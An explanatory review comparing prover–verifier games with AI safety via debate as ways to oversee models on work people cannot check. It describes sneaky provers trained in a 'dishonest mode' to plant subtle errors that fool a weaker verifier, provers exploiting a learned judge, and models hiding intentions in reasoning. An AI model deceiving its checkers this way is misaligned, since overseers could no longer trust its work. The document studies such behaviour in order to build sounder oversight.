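# Prover–verifier games compared with AI safety via debate

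## The shared problem and the two designs in outline

Prover–verifier games and AI safety via debate are two methods of training AI systems to do work that the people responsible for them cannot fully check. In both, models compete before a weaker overseer, which decides what to accept. In a prover–verifier game, the overseer is a model called the verifier, which learns during the game. In debate, the overseer is a judge, a person in the original proposal, and the models that learn are the two debaters. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the debate method. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced prover–verifier games with small neural networks, and *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied them to large language models.

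Both designs address scalable oversight, the problem of how to supervise an AI system on work its overseer cannot fully check unaided. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) treated it mostly as a shortage of time. A designer might like to reward an agent according to how happy a user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody has that long for every training example, so training relies on quicker signals, such as whether a cleaning robot has left any visible dirt on the floor. Later work focuses more on a shortage of knowledge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) describe the task as verifying the output of "systems that know things we don't". They point out that if raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, ordinary training on their ratings teaches the model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

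Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) give a programming example in *Neural Interactive Proofs*. A strong model can solve hard programming problems, but in a way people find difficult to trust. A weaker, trusted model, which could not have written the program, has to decide whether it meets its specification. For the experiments, they took Python problems with correct human-written solutions and had a language model plant a subtle bug in a second copy of each solution. The median edit distance between the two copies was seven, so the weaker model has to judge nearly identical programs. It sees them one at a time, and its only prior information is that each has a 50% chance of being buggy.

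Running tests sometimes exposes a bug, but the instructions for planting bugs specified errors that show up on a small fraction of inputs. If a bug shows up on one input in a thousand, twenty random tests will find it about 2% of the time. Somebody therefore has to know where to look. The strong model is the most likely to know, but the overseer has no reason to trust what it says.

### The idea from interactive proofs

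Theoretical computer scientists have studied this problem since 1985 as interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a weak but honest verifier questions an untrusted prover, which may be arbitrarily powerful, and then accepts or rejects its claim. The verifier doesn't need to understand how the prover found its answer, as long as it can ask questions that someone defending a falsehood would struggle to answer.

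Anil and colleagues give a simple example of a prover–verifier game. The verifier must say whether a picture contains a blue plus sign, and the prover is trained to get the answer "yes" whether or not the plus is there. The prover sends a pair of coordinates, and the verifier looks at that spot. If there is a plus, the prover can point to it. If there is none, the best it can do is point to the most plus-like patch, and the verifier can see that it is not a plus. The two networks learned this protocol by training against each other, without being given it in advance.

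The protocol has the two properties that define an interactive proof. Completeness means that some prover can get the verifier to accept a correct claim. Soundness means that the verifier rejects incorrect claims however anyone argues them. Hammond and Adam-Day allow some error in both. If the claim is true, some prover must be able to get the verifier to accept with probability at least $1-\epsilon_c$. If it is false, the verifier must reject with probability at least $1-\epsilon_s$, whatever the prover does. They also require $\epsilon_c+\epsilon_s<1$, which rules out a verifier that ignores everything and accepts with a fixed probability $q$. Such a verifier wrongly rejects true claims with probability $1-q$ and wrongly accepts false ones with probability $q$, so its error probabilities add up to exactly 1.

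Some numbers help here. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use the example of an organiser who must decide whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts by checking individual room and speaker requirements, picked at random. Say there are 20 requirements and the schedule breaks exactly one. A single check finds the conflict with probability 1/20. Fourteen different checks miss it with probability 6/20, or 0.30. That just satisfies the standard that Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, set for their own protocol, where the verifier always accepts a correct output from an honest prover and accepts an incorrect one with probability at most 1/3. (One chance in three sounds poor, but a verifier that runs such a protocol five times with fresh randomness, and accepts only if every run passes, gets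 it down to 1 in 243.)

Making fourteen checks instead of twenty doesn't save much work, though. Random checks work well when a false claim has to be false in many places, but badly when there is only one planted bug. Adding a second strong model is attractive because an opponent that knows where the bug is, and gains by pointing it out, could reduce the number of checks to one.

So far we have assumed that the organiser makes no mistakes. If the organiser wrongly sees a conflict in one check out of a hundred, a good schedule survives fourteen checks with probability $0.99^{14}$, or about 87%. Every extra check guards against false claims but also gives a true claim another chance to fail, and this trade-off is central to Zhang and colleagues' analysis. Classical theory avoids the issue because its verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, which people and neural networks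 do not.

For completeness, Kirchner and colleagues ask that the prover usually produce correct solutions and that the verifier usually accept them. For soundness, they ask that the verifier rarely accept incorrect solutions under a limited set of attacks by provers from the same model family. This is far weaker than a guarantee against all provers, and they acknowledge that they have no simple way to test for the stronger property.

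Debate also departs from the classical picture by adding a second prover who wants the opposite verdict. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that the power this adds depends on assuming that the two models are equally able and that one of them argues for the truth, which may not be realistic.

### Labels, legibility and consultancy

A ground-truth label records the correct answer and is obtained independently of the models in the game. In the programming task, the labels come from test cases that the overseer never sees. Kirchner and colleagues used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. Their game needs labels during training, and they leave training without them to future work. Irving and colleagues, by contrast, designed debate for questions too complicated for a human to judge directly, and the debaters' reward depends only on the judge's verdict.

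Oversight is hard where labels are scarce. Anyone who trains a prover–verifier game on labelled problems is therefore assuming that the verifier's ability to spot errors and the prover's habit of writing clearly will carry over to problems for which nobody has the answer.

In the 2024 paper, legibility means how easily an overseer can tell whether a solution is correct by reading it. Legibility differs from correctness, since a program can pass every test and still be impossible to follow. A legible solution lets the reader check the answer but need not reflect how the model reached it internally. Kirchner and colleagues count outputs as legible only if readers accept correct solutions and aren't fooled by similar-looking incorrect ones. They measured this by giving human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution.

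Consultancy is a protocol in which one model argues to a judge for an assigned answer, right or wrong, with no opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline for debate, using a single expert who had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. They meant it to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, in which a possibly dishonest expert faces a judge who knows less. Kirchner and colleagues place their game closer to consultancy than to debate because their verifier sees one solution at a time, without an opposing argument. But their verifier also trains against provers that try to deceive it, which an ordinary consultancy judge does not. An experiment in which debate beats consultancy therefore doesn't show whether debate beats a prover–verifier game.

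### Two notions of equilibrium

Both designs depend on a claim about where training will end up if every player pursues its own reward. Game theory has two standard ways to state such a claim. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by being the only one to change its strategy. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy first, knowing that the others will respond in their own best interest.

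The blue plus sign shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the verifier ignores all messages and the prover sends random coordinates. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, because the current messages carry no information and the verifier would ignore better ones. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the verifier learns nothing from the prover. Suppose instead that the verifier commits first, before seeing the picture, to accept if there is a plus where the prover points. The prover's best response is then to point at a real plus whenever one exists. Anil and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, the Stackelberg equilibria in which the verifier leads in this way are exactly the complete and sound protocols.

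The verifier must commit before the prover. If the prover commits first, the verifier can learn to use any pattern in the prover's messages that separates pictures with a plus from pictures without one. The prover's best strategy is then to send messages that contain no information, a failure Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone".

Irving and colleagues hope that in every Nash equilibrium of debate, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. This hope depends on the claim, which they present as empirical, that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Even if either design has a desirable equilibrium, training real neural networks is not guaranteed to find it.

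### The same program in both designs

In a toy example, a program must return the second-largest distinct value in a list of numbers. A faulty program sorts the list in ascending order and returns the second-to-last element. This works on most lists, but on the list 5, 5, 3 it returns 5 instead of 3.

In the 2024 version of the prover–verifier game, one model plays two roles. As the helpful prover, it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and as the sneaky prover, for incorrect solutions that convince it. The sneaky prover might submit the faulty program with a fluent explanation that the list is sorted, so the second-to-last element must be the second largest. The verifier reads this single submission and scores it. If the score is high, the correctness label shows that it was wrong, and further training pushes the verifier to score such programs lower, perhaps by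 making it attend to repeated values. In the next round, the sneaky prover needs a subtler bug. Training also pushes the helpful prover to write programs that the verifier can recognise as correct, for instance by removing duplicates in a separate, visible step.

In a debate, one debater argues that the program meets its specification and the other argues that it doesn't. The debater against the program names the list 5, 5, 3. Its opponent may claim that the program returns 3 on that list. The first debater then points out that the sorted list is 3, 5, 5, and that the second-to-last element is 5. The judge only has to look at three numbers in order, and doesn't have to understand the whole program or imagine every possible input. The judge's decision alone determines the winner, and no test results are used. If the program were correct, the debater against it would have to invent a failure,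 and its opponent could disprove the claim by tracing the program on that input. Hammond and Adam-Day observe that, for code generally, the two sides have unequal work, because one has to show a single bug while the other has to defend every line.

The table sets the designs side by side, with the 2021 game in its own column because its single prover always argues for "yes".

| | Debate, 2018 | Prover–verifier game, 2021 | Language-model version, 2024 |
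|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Two debaters and a judge | One prover and one verifier | One prover in two roles, helpful and sneaky, and one verifier |
| Who learns | The debaters | The prover and the verifier | The prover and the verifier |
| What the overseer sees | The question, both answers and the whole exchange | The problem and one message from the prover | The problem and one solution at a time |
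| What earns the strong models their reward | The judge's verdict in their favour | A "yes" from the verifier, true or not | Helpful role: a correct solution that convinces. Sneaky role: an incorrect solution that convinces |
| What earns the overseer its reward | Nothing within the game | Agreement with the ground-truth label | Telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, according to the labels |

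## How a prover–verifier game is trained

The prover in the 2021 game, which always argues for "yes", and the verifier each have their own loss, a number that training pushes down. The prover reads the input $x$ and sends a message $z$. The verifier reads the message, along with as much of the input as it can take in, and assigns a probability to each answer. If $y$ is the true answer and 1 stands for "yes", Anil and colleagues give the verifier and the prover these losses:

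$$\mathcal{L}_v = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_v(y \mid x, z)\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_p = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_v(1 \mid x, z)\right]$$

Suppose the true answer is "no", and the prover's message leads the verifier to give "yes" a probability of 0.9. The prover's loss is then $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.11, and the verifier's is $-\log 0.1$, or about 2.30. If the verifier learns to lower the probability to 0.1, the two losses swap. When the true answer is "yes", the two losses are identical, so the prover does best by sending whatever helps the verifier recognize that. The prover's goal in both cases is to raise the probability of "yes", which means misleading the verifier when the true answer is "no".

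### The toy experiments

In the blue-plus task, every picture is a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue cells containing one 3-by-3 plus, which is either red or blue. The verifier can process only part of the grid, so it needs advice on where to look.

Anil and colleagues also built a smaller task, the binary erasure channel, in which a proof is a single token. The prover sees one bit, 0 or 1, and sends one of 16 tokens. The verifier sees only the token and must guess the bit. The prover can't send token 1 when the bit is 0, or token 0 when the bit is 1, but it can always send any of the other 14, which therefore prove nothing. Token 1 proves that the bit is 1, so a prover that always argues for 1 should send it whenever it can, and the verifier should answer "1" only when it sees that token. The networks learned this protocol in stages. The verifier first learned that token 0 means the bit is 0,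 and soon afterwards, around training step 400, it learned to accept only token 1.

Finding a verifier-led Stackelberg equilibrium means working out the prover's best response at every step. This takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues instead alternated updates to the two networks, with five verifier updates for each prover update in the erasure task. This method aims for a Nash equilibrium, which can be useless, so they then had to test what the networks had learned.

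The verifier's accuracy during training is a poor test of whether it checks the prover's messages, because it can score well by relying on an accidental feature of those messages that correlates with the label. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways. They continued training the prover, and they separately used a numerical optimiser to adjust the messages directly to maximise the verifier's confidence in "yes". The frozen verifiers still accepted every true case on both tasks. Their score for rejecting false cases was 1.0 except against the optimised messages in the plus task, where it was 0.99.

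For comparison, they trained other verifiers with a fully cooperative prover, which always argued for the right answer. These verifiers also accepted every true case but scored zero on false cases, because the prover never gave them a false argument to practice rejecting. (The results label this score precision, but a verifier that accepts every true case can't have zero precision. The captions call it specificity, the share of false cases that the verifier rejects, which fits.)

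These results are encouraging, but they come from problems where a person could have written the right protocol by hand. Anil and colleagues also point out that their verifiers may accept false proofs that neither attack could find.

### One round with language models

For the language-model version, Kirchner and colleagues began with a standard collection of grade-school problems and added 100,000 synthetic ones, generated with ChatGPT and validated. They randomly assigned half of the training problems to the prover and half to the verifier, so the two never trained on the same problem. Both models came from the GPT-4 family. According to OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the prover had about a thousand times the verifier's pretraining compute, and neither model had extensive post-training.

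Each round of training then goes as follows.

1. Sample solutions to the verifier's half of the problems from the starting model and from the provers of all earlier rounds. An automatic grader compares each final answer with the known one, and each prover contributes equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
2. Train a verifier on this pool to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
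3. Hold the verifier fixed and train a prover on the other half of the problems by reinforcement learning, assigning it the helpful or the sneaky role at random each time.
4. Stop, in the main run, when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Then start the next round.

The first pool contains only the starting model's own solutions, so the first verifier learns from unintentional mistakes. Deliberately deceptive solutions enter the pool from the second round on. Both models return to their initial weights at the start of every round, and only the pool of solutions changes. Any gain in the verifier's robustness therefore has to come from the deceptive solutions collected in earlier rounds. The pool has to keep these solutions because resetting the verifier's weights erases what it learned from them.

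The verifier gives each solution $z$ a score $V(x,z)$, which can be any real number. It learns by comparing two solutions to the same problem. Write $c_1$ and $c_2$ for their correctness, 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if not. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \sigma\Big(\big(V(x,z_1)-V(x,z_2)\big)\cdot \operatorname{sign}(c_1-c_2)\Big)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(x,z)^2\right]$$

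where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability. (The paper prints the first term without its minus sign, but describes it as maximising the likelihood that correct solutions rank higher, which requires one.) If a correct solution scores 2 and an incorrect one scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, and the first term comes to 0.20. With the scores the other way round, it comes to 1.70. If both solutions are correct, or both incorrect, the sign is zero and the pair teaches the verifier nothing. The second term keeps scores close to zero. Without it, the verifier could add any constant to all the scores for a problem and the loss would stay the same.

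The prover's two roles differ only in the prompt. The prompt for the sneaky role turns on a "dishonest mode", in which the model is told to plant a subtle flaw that changes the answer and not to point it out. The prompt also warns of negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious.

### The prover's reward

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards for the prover and got the best results from one they call signed relative convincingness. The prover writes a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role, and the trainer subtracts the batch's average score from each. Call the centred score $V'$. A correct solution fits the helpful role, and an incorrect one fits the sneaky role. The reward is

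$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

For example, suppose a batch of four solutions has centred scores 2, 1, −1 and −2, and the first and third are correct. In training, each role produces its own batch, but using the same four solutions for both makes the difference easier to see.

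| Solution | Final answer | Centred score | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| B | Incorrect | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| C | Correct | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| D | Incorrect | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Solution C shows how the game pushes the helpful prover towards legibility. The answer is right, but the verifier rates it less convincing than average, so the helpful prover gets no more reward for it than for the wrong answer in B. To get more, it has to write solutions that a much weaker model can recognise as correct. Similarly, the sneaky prover gets −1 for D, a wrong answer that looks wrong.

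Under the flat penalty, a prover in the helpful role loses only 0.3 for a wrong solution that scores 0.3 above average, but loses 1 for a correct solution that scores 0.3 below average. Kirchner and colleagues prove that the game's equilibria correspond to complete and sound verification, but only for rewards that rank every solution that fits the role above every solution that doesn't. The reward they relied on doesn't meet this condition, so the proof doesn't cover it. They chose it deliberately because training went better when convincingness came first.

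### Fooling the verifier takes longer

In the main run, both prover roles became steadily more convincing to the verifier within each round. In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover eventually found wrong solutions that scored as well as the helpful prover's right ones. This took more and more training steps, and the sneaky prover had difficulty doing it in later rounds. OpenAI reports that training ended once the sneaky prover could no longer convince the verifier with wrong solutions.

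This could have been a side effect of the shared network, since training it for the helpful role might have held it back in the sneaky role. To find out, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers that played only the sneaky role, using each of the three rewards, against verifiers from five successive rounds. These attackers also took longer to succeed against later verifiers. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers from after the first round. When it had a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round 4.

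The number of steps measures how much effort an attack takes, and nobody knows what an attacker would have found with 80,000 steps. The criterion for success was also based on an average. For two of the attacks, 95% of the attacker's solutions had to be wrong, and the wrong ones had to score as high, on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones. A verifier could withstand such an attack and still accept many wrong solutions.

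The size of the verifier mattered at the extremes. Training went much the same way when the verifier had between about $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-1.8}$ of the prover's compute. At $10^{-4}$, training became unstable, and the provers were weak and hard to follow. For example, one solution to a problem about the age of a girl's father starts with a long passage about introducing useful notations and concludes that he paid 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the provers were accurate but their solutions were hard to read, and the verifier didn't become more robust from round to round.

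Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better training settings would have fixed the failures at both extremes of verifier size, but they suspect the sizes themselves were the problem. A very small verifier may be unable to check the work at all. A verifier the same size as the prover may make mistakes that the sneaky prover can more easily predict. If that is right, a gap in ability between the two players helps the verifier in one respect, because it makes the verifier's mistakes harder to predict.

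In early rounds, sneaky solutions often contained several obvious errors and sentences that didn't follow from each other. A later one makes a single mistake. It concerns two flatmates who share the cost of painting rooms totalling 1,150 square feet, when a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to 4 gallons instead of 3 and charges each flatmate $100 instead of $75. GPT-4's ratings of short stretches of the sneaky solutions fit this pattern, as the average improved while the worst stretch of each solution stayed bad. Solutions like these might help train models to criticise other models' work.

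### What people could check

The verifier stands in for a human reader, so the main human study tested whether solutions written for a small model are also easier for people to judge. In it, 75 contractors judged solutions from the helpful prover at different rounds, from the starting model, and from a prover trained only to be correct. They had 45 seconds for each solution, no calculator or scratch paper, and no feedback on their accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect solutions, limited each person to four hours of work, and dropped four people whose judgements were no better than chance, which left 15,983 judgements.

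Over the rounds of training, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and needed less time to judge them correctly. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, and the prover was solving substantially more problems. The training involved no people, and Kirchner and colleagues write that they were surprised by how well legibility to a small model carried over to people.

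The incorrect solutions in this study were the helpful prover's own mistakes. The evidence on deliberately deceptive solutions comes from an earlier pilot with only 10 contractors, who had a minute for each solution. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions fell from round to round, which is consistent with the flaws becoming subtler. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or boredom could have lowered their accuracy, or practice could have masked a steeper decline. Kirchner and colleagues warn that the pilot is potentially flawed for this reason. They still report the decline on sneaky solutions in their abstract, alongside the improvement on helpful ones, without the warning.

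There is decent evidence from 2024 that the game makes honest work easier to check, in one subject and under time pressure. There is much less evidence about whether people can catch a model that is trying to fool them.

### Why the other rewards did worse

The second reward, correctness-gated convincingness, is closer to the theory. A solution that fits the prover's role receives the verifier's score, and any other solution receives a fixed penalty of −2. If the raw scores in the example above equalled the centred ones, the helpful prover would get −1 for solution C, the unconvincing correct answer, and −2 for solution B, the convincing wrong one, so the correct answer would now score higher.

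In practice, this let the sneaky prover learn quickly to give wrong answers but slowly to make them convincing. The number of steps it needed to fool the verifier fell between rounds 1 and 3 and rose again only from round 5. Kirchner and colleagues think the two roles settled into different styles. If one style nearly always goes with right answers and the other with wrong ones, the verifier can classify its training examples correctly by recognising the style, so training doesn't push it to learn to check the arithmetic. Anil and colleagues worried about the same kind of tell in an earlier setting.

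A small classifier, trained to tell which role had written a solution, supports the explanation. Under signed relative convincingness, it could separate the roles almost perfectly by the end of the first round but did little better than chance throughout the last. Under the correctness-gated reward, it could separate them easily in every round. The flat penalty for unconvincing solutions probably helps because it keeps both roles writing in whatever style the verifier currently scores highly. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for signed relative convincingness, then reused it for the correctness-gated reward. They also never showed people the solutions produced under the correctness-gated reward.

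Under the third reward, the prover has no assigned role and is rewarded with the verifier's score, whether the solution is right or wrong. They call this iterative Goodharting, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. It resembles ordinary training on human preferences, where a model maximises the score of a learned judge. Correctness affects the reward only through the verifier, so once the prover finds a weakness there, nothing else in the reward favours right answers. Each round ran until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, and solutions from the whole run then went into the next verifier's pool.

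The verifiers generally became harder to exploit in this way. They improved only some of the time against attackers trained with the other two rewards. Human accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds, but that result comes from the same flawed pilot, so it is weak evidence that the method fails to improve legibility.

### The legibility tax

The prover trained only for correctness, without a verifier, became the most accurate model in the 2024 experiments. Its solutions grew longer as it worked each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when checking these highly optimised solutions as when checking less optimised ones.

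The helpful prover stayed readable but solved fewer problems. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report it as 60% accuracy, against 80% when training for correctness alone. OpenAI describes the same result as keeping half of the improvement from training for correctness alone. A developer competing on accuracy would be reluctant to lose a quarter of the problems its model could have solved.

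The models in that comparison are old, and developers now routinely train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) took 84,396 pieces of written reasoning from 12 openly available models, showed two much weaker models increasingly long opening parts of each piece, and recorded how often the weak models then reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to help the weak models less (the correlation was −0.39), but there were large exceptions. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, ranked 11th in helping the weak models, while Kimi-K2-Thinking was third in accuracy and ranked first, and DeepSeek-R1 was close behind it in accuracy and ranked third. The researchers' conclusion in the abstract that the best-performing models rank lowest is therefore overstated.

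The tax may also depend on how strict the standard of legibility is. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 reasoning tasks, rewarding only correct answers. They counted its reasoning as sufficient if another model, given the reasoning with the answer removed, guessed the same answer with and without seeing the question. Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. When they added rewards for sufficiency and for reasoning that affected the answer, both measures improved and accuracy stayed level with training on correct answers alone.

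Yu and colleagues achieved legibility without losing accuracy, but of an easier kind than a prover–verifier game requires. Their reader was GPT-4o-mini, chosen because it was strong, whereas a prover–verifier game requires a weak reader. Their measure also ignores whether the answer is right, so clear reasoning towards a wrong answer would pass, and no model was trained to deceive the reader.

### A separate translator

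Kirchner and colleagues suspected that part of the legibility tax arose because the prover had to work out the answer in the same text that the verifier read. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn the result into a readable proof. This might also be safer, since training a model to make its reasoning please a reader could teach it to hide its intentions in that reasoning.

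Kim and Lee built a version of this called a decoupled prover–verifier game. They first train a solver for correctness alone and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer and argue convincingly for it. In its sneaky role, it sees the true answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier learns to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, as before.

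This changes what completeness means. In the 2024 game, the helpful prover had to be correct and convincing on every problem. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the translation when the solver is right. This seems more natural, since a model can give checkable answers to some problems and get others wrong. They prove that the equilibria of their idealised game correspond to translators that are faithful and checkable.

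Their training reward resembles signed relative convincingness. A translation gets −2 if it breaks its role, for instance by changing the solver's answer in the faithful role, or if it scores at or below the average for its batch. Above the average, a sneaky translation earns its normalised score. A faithful one earns its score if the solver was right and loses that amount if the solver was wrong. With their batches of four, no normalised score can exceed about 1.7, so a faithful translation of a wrong answer always loses less by scoring above average than by scoring below it, even though the last rule appears to teach the translator to make wrong answers unconvincing.

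Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat as solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B, about a fifth of that size, as verifier. They trained on 16,000 grade-school problems, half for each side, for eight rounds. On 1,024 test problems, the original model solved 9.6%, and their reproduction of the ordinary game reached 22.3%. After training for correctness, the solver reached 57.0%, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier was improving.

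The accuracy result is less impressive than it looks. The faithful translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, so the translator can preserve accuracy just by copying that answer, which it did 99.8% of the time.

There is little evidence on whether the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee did no human study, and they judged from samples that the solutions became shorter and better structured. In one sample problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator writes down 42, calculates that 3 × 42 is 126, and gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps and gives the answer as 126. To tell which solution is right, a reader has to notice the missing step and do the addition alone. The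 faithful translator's version from before training was wordy but showed the addition.

The comparison with the ordinary game also has problems. The ordinary prover had to write its proof straight away, while the translator could start from a finished solution, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may explain part of the gap. They also stopped the ordinary game after four rounds, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one, and changed several details of the 2024 method. They found a gap of almost 35 percentage points between the ordinary game and the solver, much larger than the 20 they attribute to Kirchner and colleagues. Separating the solver from the explainer still looks like a sensible way to avoid the tax, but a convincing test would need human readers, stronger models and an ordinary prover that can reason before it writes.

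### Versions without a sneaky prover

Zhang and colleagues observe that prover–verifier games have mainly been used to train models to write checkable answers. In the self-proving models of Amit and colleagues, a verifier instead checks each answer when someone uses the model. The verifier is a fixed, hand-written procedure that queries the model about the answer. This restores the strict guarantee of soundness against any prover, but only for problems where somebody can write such a procedure.

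Hammond and Adam-Day stay closer to the 2021 game and train a verifier to judge code with help from stronger models it cannot trust. Most other recent methods that train a solver and a verifier together have no player trained to deceive. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) describes one such method, RL-Tango. Its verifier learns to judge each step of a solution, although its reward depends only on the final outcome, and its judgements are then used to train the solver. The two are trained together mainly out of concern that a verifier trained on a fixed supply of poor solutions will learn to judge badly.

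*CoVerRL* (2026) trains one model as both solver and verifier, without known answers. The model solves each problem many times, and the majority answer serves as a provisional label. The majority can be wrong, so the model, acting as verifier, filters out majority answers that look wrong. Better filtering gives the solver more accurate labels, and the solver's answers then give the verifier better material to learn from. The method depends on the verifier catching errors that the same model makes consistently, and no opponent searches for the errors it misses.

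Cooperation can also go wrong more directly. *$V_1$* (2026) describes a method that trains a single model to write solutions and score them in pairs, rewarding scores close to the truth. If both solutions in a pair can be wrong, the model may drift towards writing empty or obviously wrong solutions, because these are the easiest to score correctly. To prevent this, the method trains the verifier only on pairs that contain at least one correct solution. Signed relative convincingness blocks the same shortcut through the prover's reward, since a solution that the verifier scores below average earns −1 in either role.

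## How debate works

Unlike a prover–verifier game, debate has no known answers to train on, so it relies on a second debater to point out errors.

### The rules

In the version that Irving and colleagues describe, a debate runs as follows.

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
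4. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner.

The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as "pick the debater who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. If one has a 70% chance of winning, the other has 30%, and neither gains by hiding the other's lies or mistakes. Irving and colleagues considered giving both debaters an extra reward for honesty, but nobody can define honesty in advance, and the debaters could earn the reward by agreeing on lies that sound consistent.

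The debaters learn by self-play, the method behind the strongest Go programs, in which one network plays both sides. Both sides therefore improve together and stay equally strong. If one debater were much stronger, it might get away with lies that its opponent couldn't refute. Self-play doesn't remove any advantage from speaking first or last, but the designer can correct for that by having the debaters speak simultaneously or by running each debate twice with the order swapped.

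Unlike contestants in a school debate, the debaters choose their own answers, so both can defend the same one if it is the easiest to defend. A debater can also win by refuting a single point, even if it ignores the rest. This would be unfair when an argument combines many weak pieces of evidence, so the debater has to say how confident it is in each piece, and its opponent can attack only overconfidence. A debater may also answer that nobody can know, but then it has to defend that answer against an opponent who says otherwise.

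### One path through the argument

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it. The Alaska debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which puts Alaska ahead. The Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which puts Bali ahead again.

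The judge has now changed sides twice, and may have felt sure each time. The debate therefore continues, even if the judge feels ready to decide, until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind with another statement and resigns.

A full comparison of the two destinations would form a tree of arguments about beaches, prices, weather and much else, with objections to each point and replies to each objection. If debaters had five options for each statement, the tree would contain 15,625 different lines of argument six statements long, and a debate would follow just one of them.

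One line of argument can be enough because the debaters choose it. The debater arguing for Alaska is trying to win, so it raises the best objection to Bali that it can find. If that objection fails, weaker ones would presumably have failed too. Similarly, the best opening move in Go depends on every possible continuation, but a novice can get evidence about a move by watching two strong players finish one game and counting the score. If the players are weak, the score is poor evidence.

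A debater can't change its answer halfway through. If the debater who proposed Alaska responds to Bali by proposing Hawaii, it loses, even if Hawaii is the best choice, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska. It can win with Hawaii only by proposing it at the start.

### Counting primes by halves

There are 168 prime numbers up to 1,000, 95 of them below 500, according to a table in *How Many Primes are There?*. Suppose the judge can add and can test whether one number is prime, but has no time to test a thousand. One debater, the claimant, says there are 170 primes up to 1,000. The other, the challenger, disputes this.

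Irving and colleagues use a rule that makes the claimant split its total between the two halves of the range. The true counts are 95 and 73. The claimant's figures have to add up to 170, so at least one of them must be false. If it gives the correct 95 for the lower half, it has to claim 75 for the upper half. The challenger picks the upper half, and the claimant has to split 75 in the same way. A debate might go like this:

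| Range in dispute | Claimed number of primes | True number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 170 | 168 |
| 501 to 1,000 | 75 | 73 |
| 751 to 1,000 | 38 | 36 |
| 751 to 875 | 19 | 18 |
| 851 alone, after further halvings | 1 | 0 |

In the fourth row, the claimant claims one prime too many in each half. This doesn't help the claimant, because the challenger can now choose between two false claims. After about ten halvings, only the number 851 is left, and the judge finds that it is 23 × 37 and so not prime. The judge has done about ten additions and one primality test. A range a billion times longer would take only about thirty more halvings.

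If the claimant had said 168, it could have split every total truthfully. Whichever half the challenger picked, the debate would have ended at a number the claimant had right. The claimant therefore does best by telling the truth from the start. Prime counting belongs to PSPACE, a very large class of problems that debate can settle in theory if the debaters have unlimited computing power.

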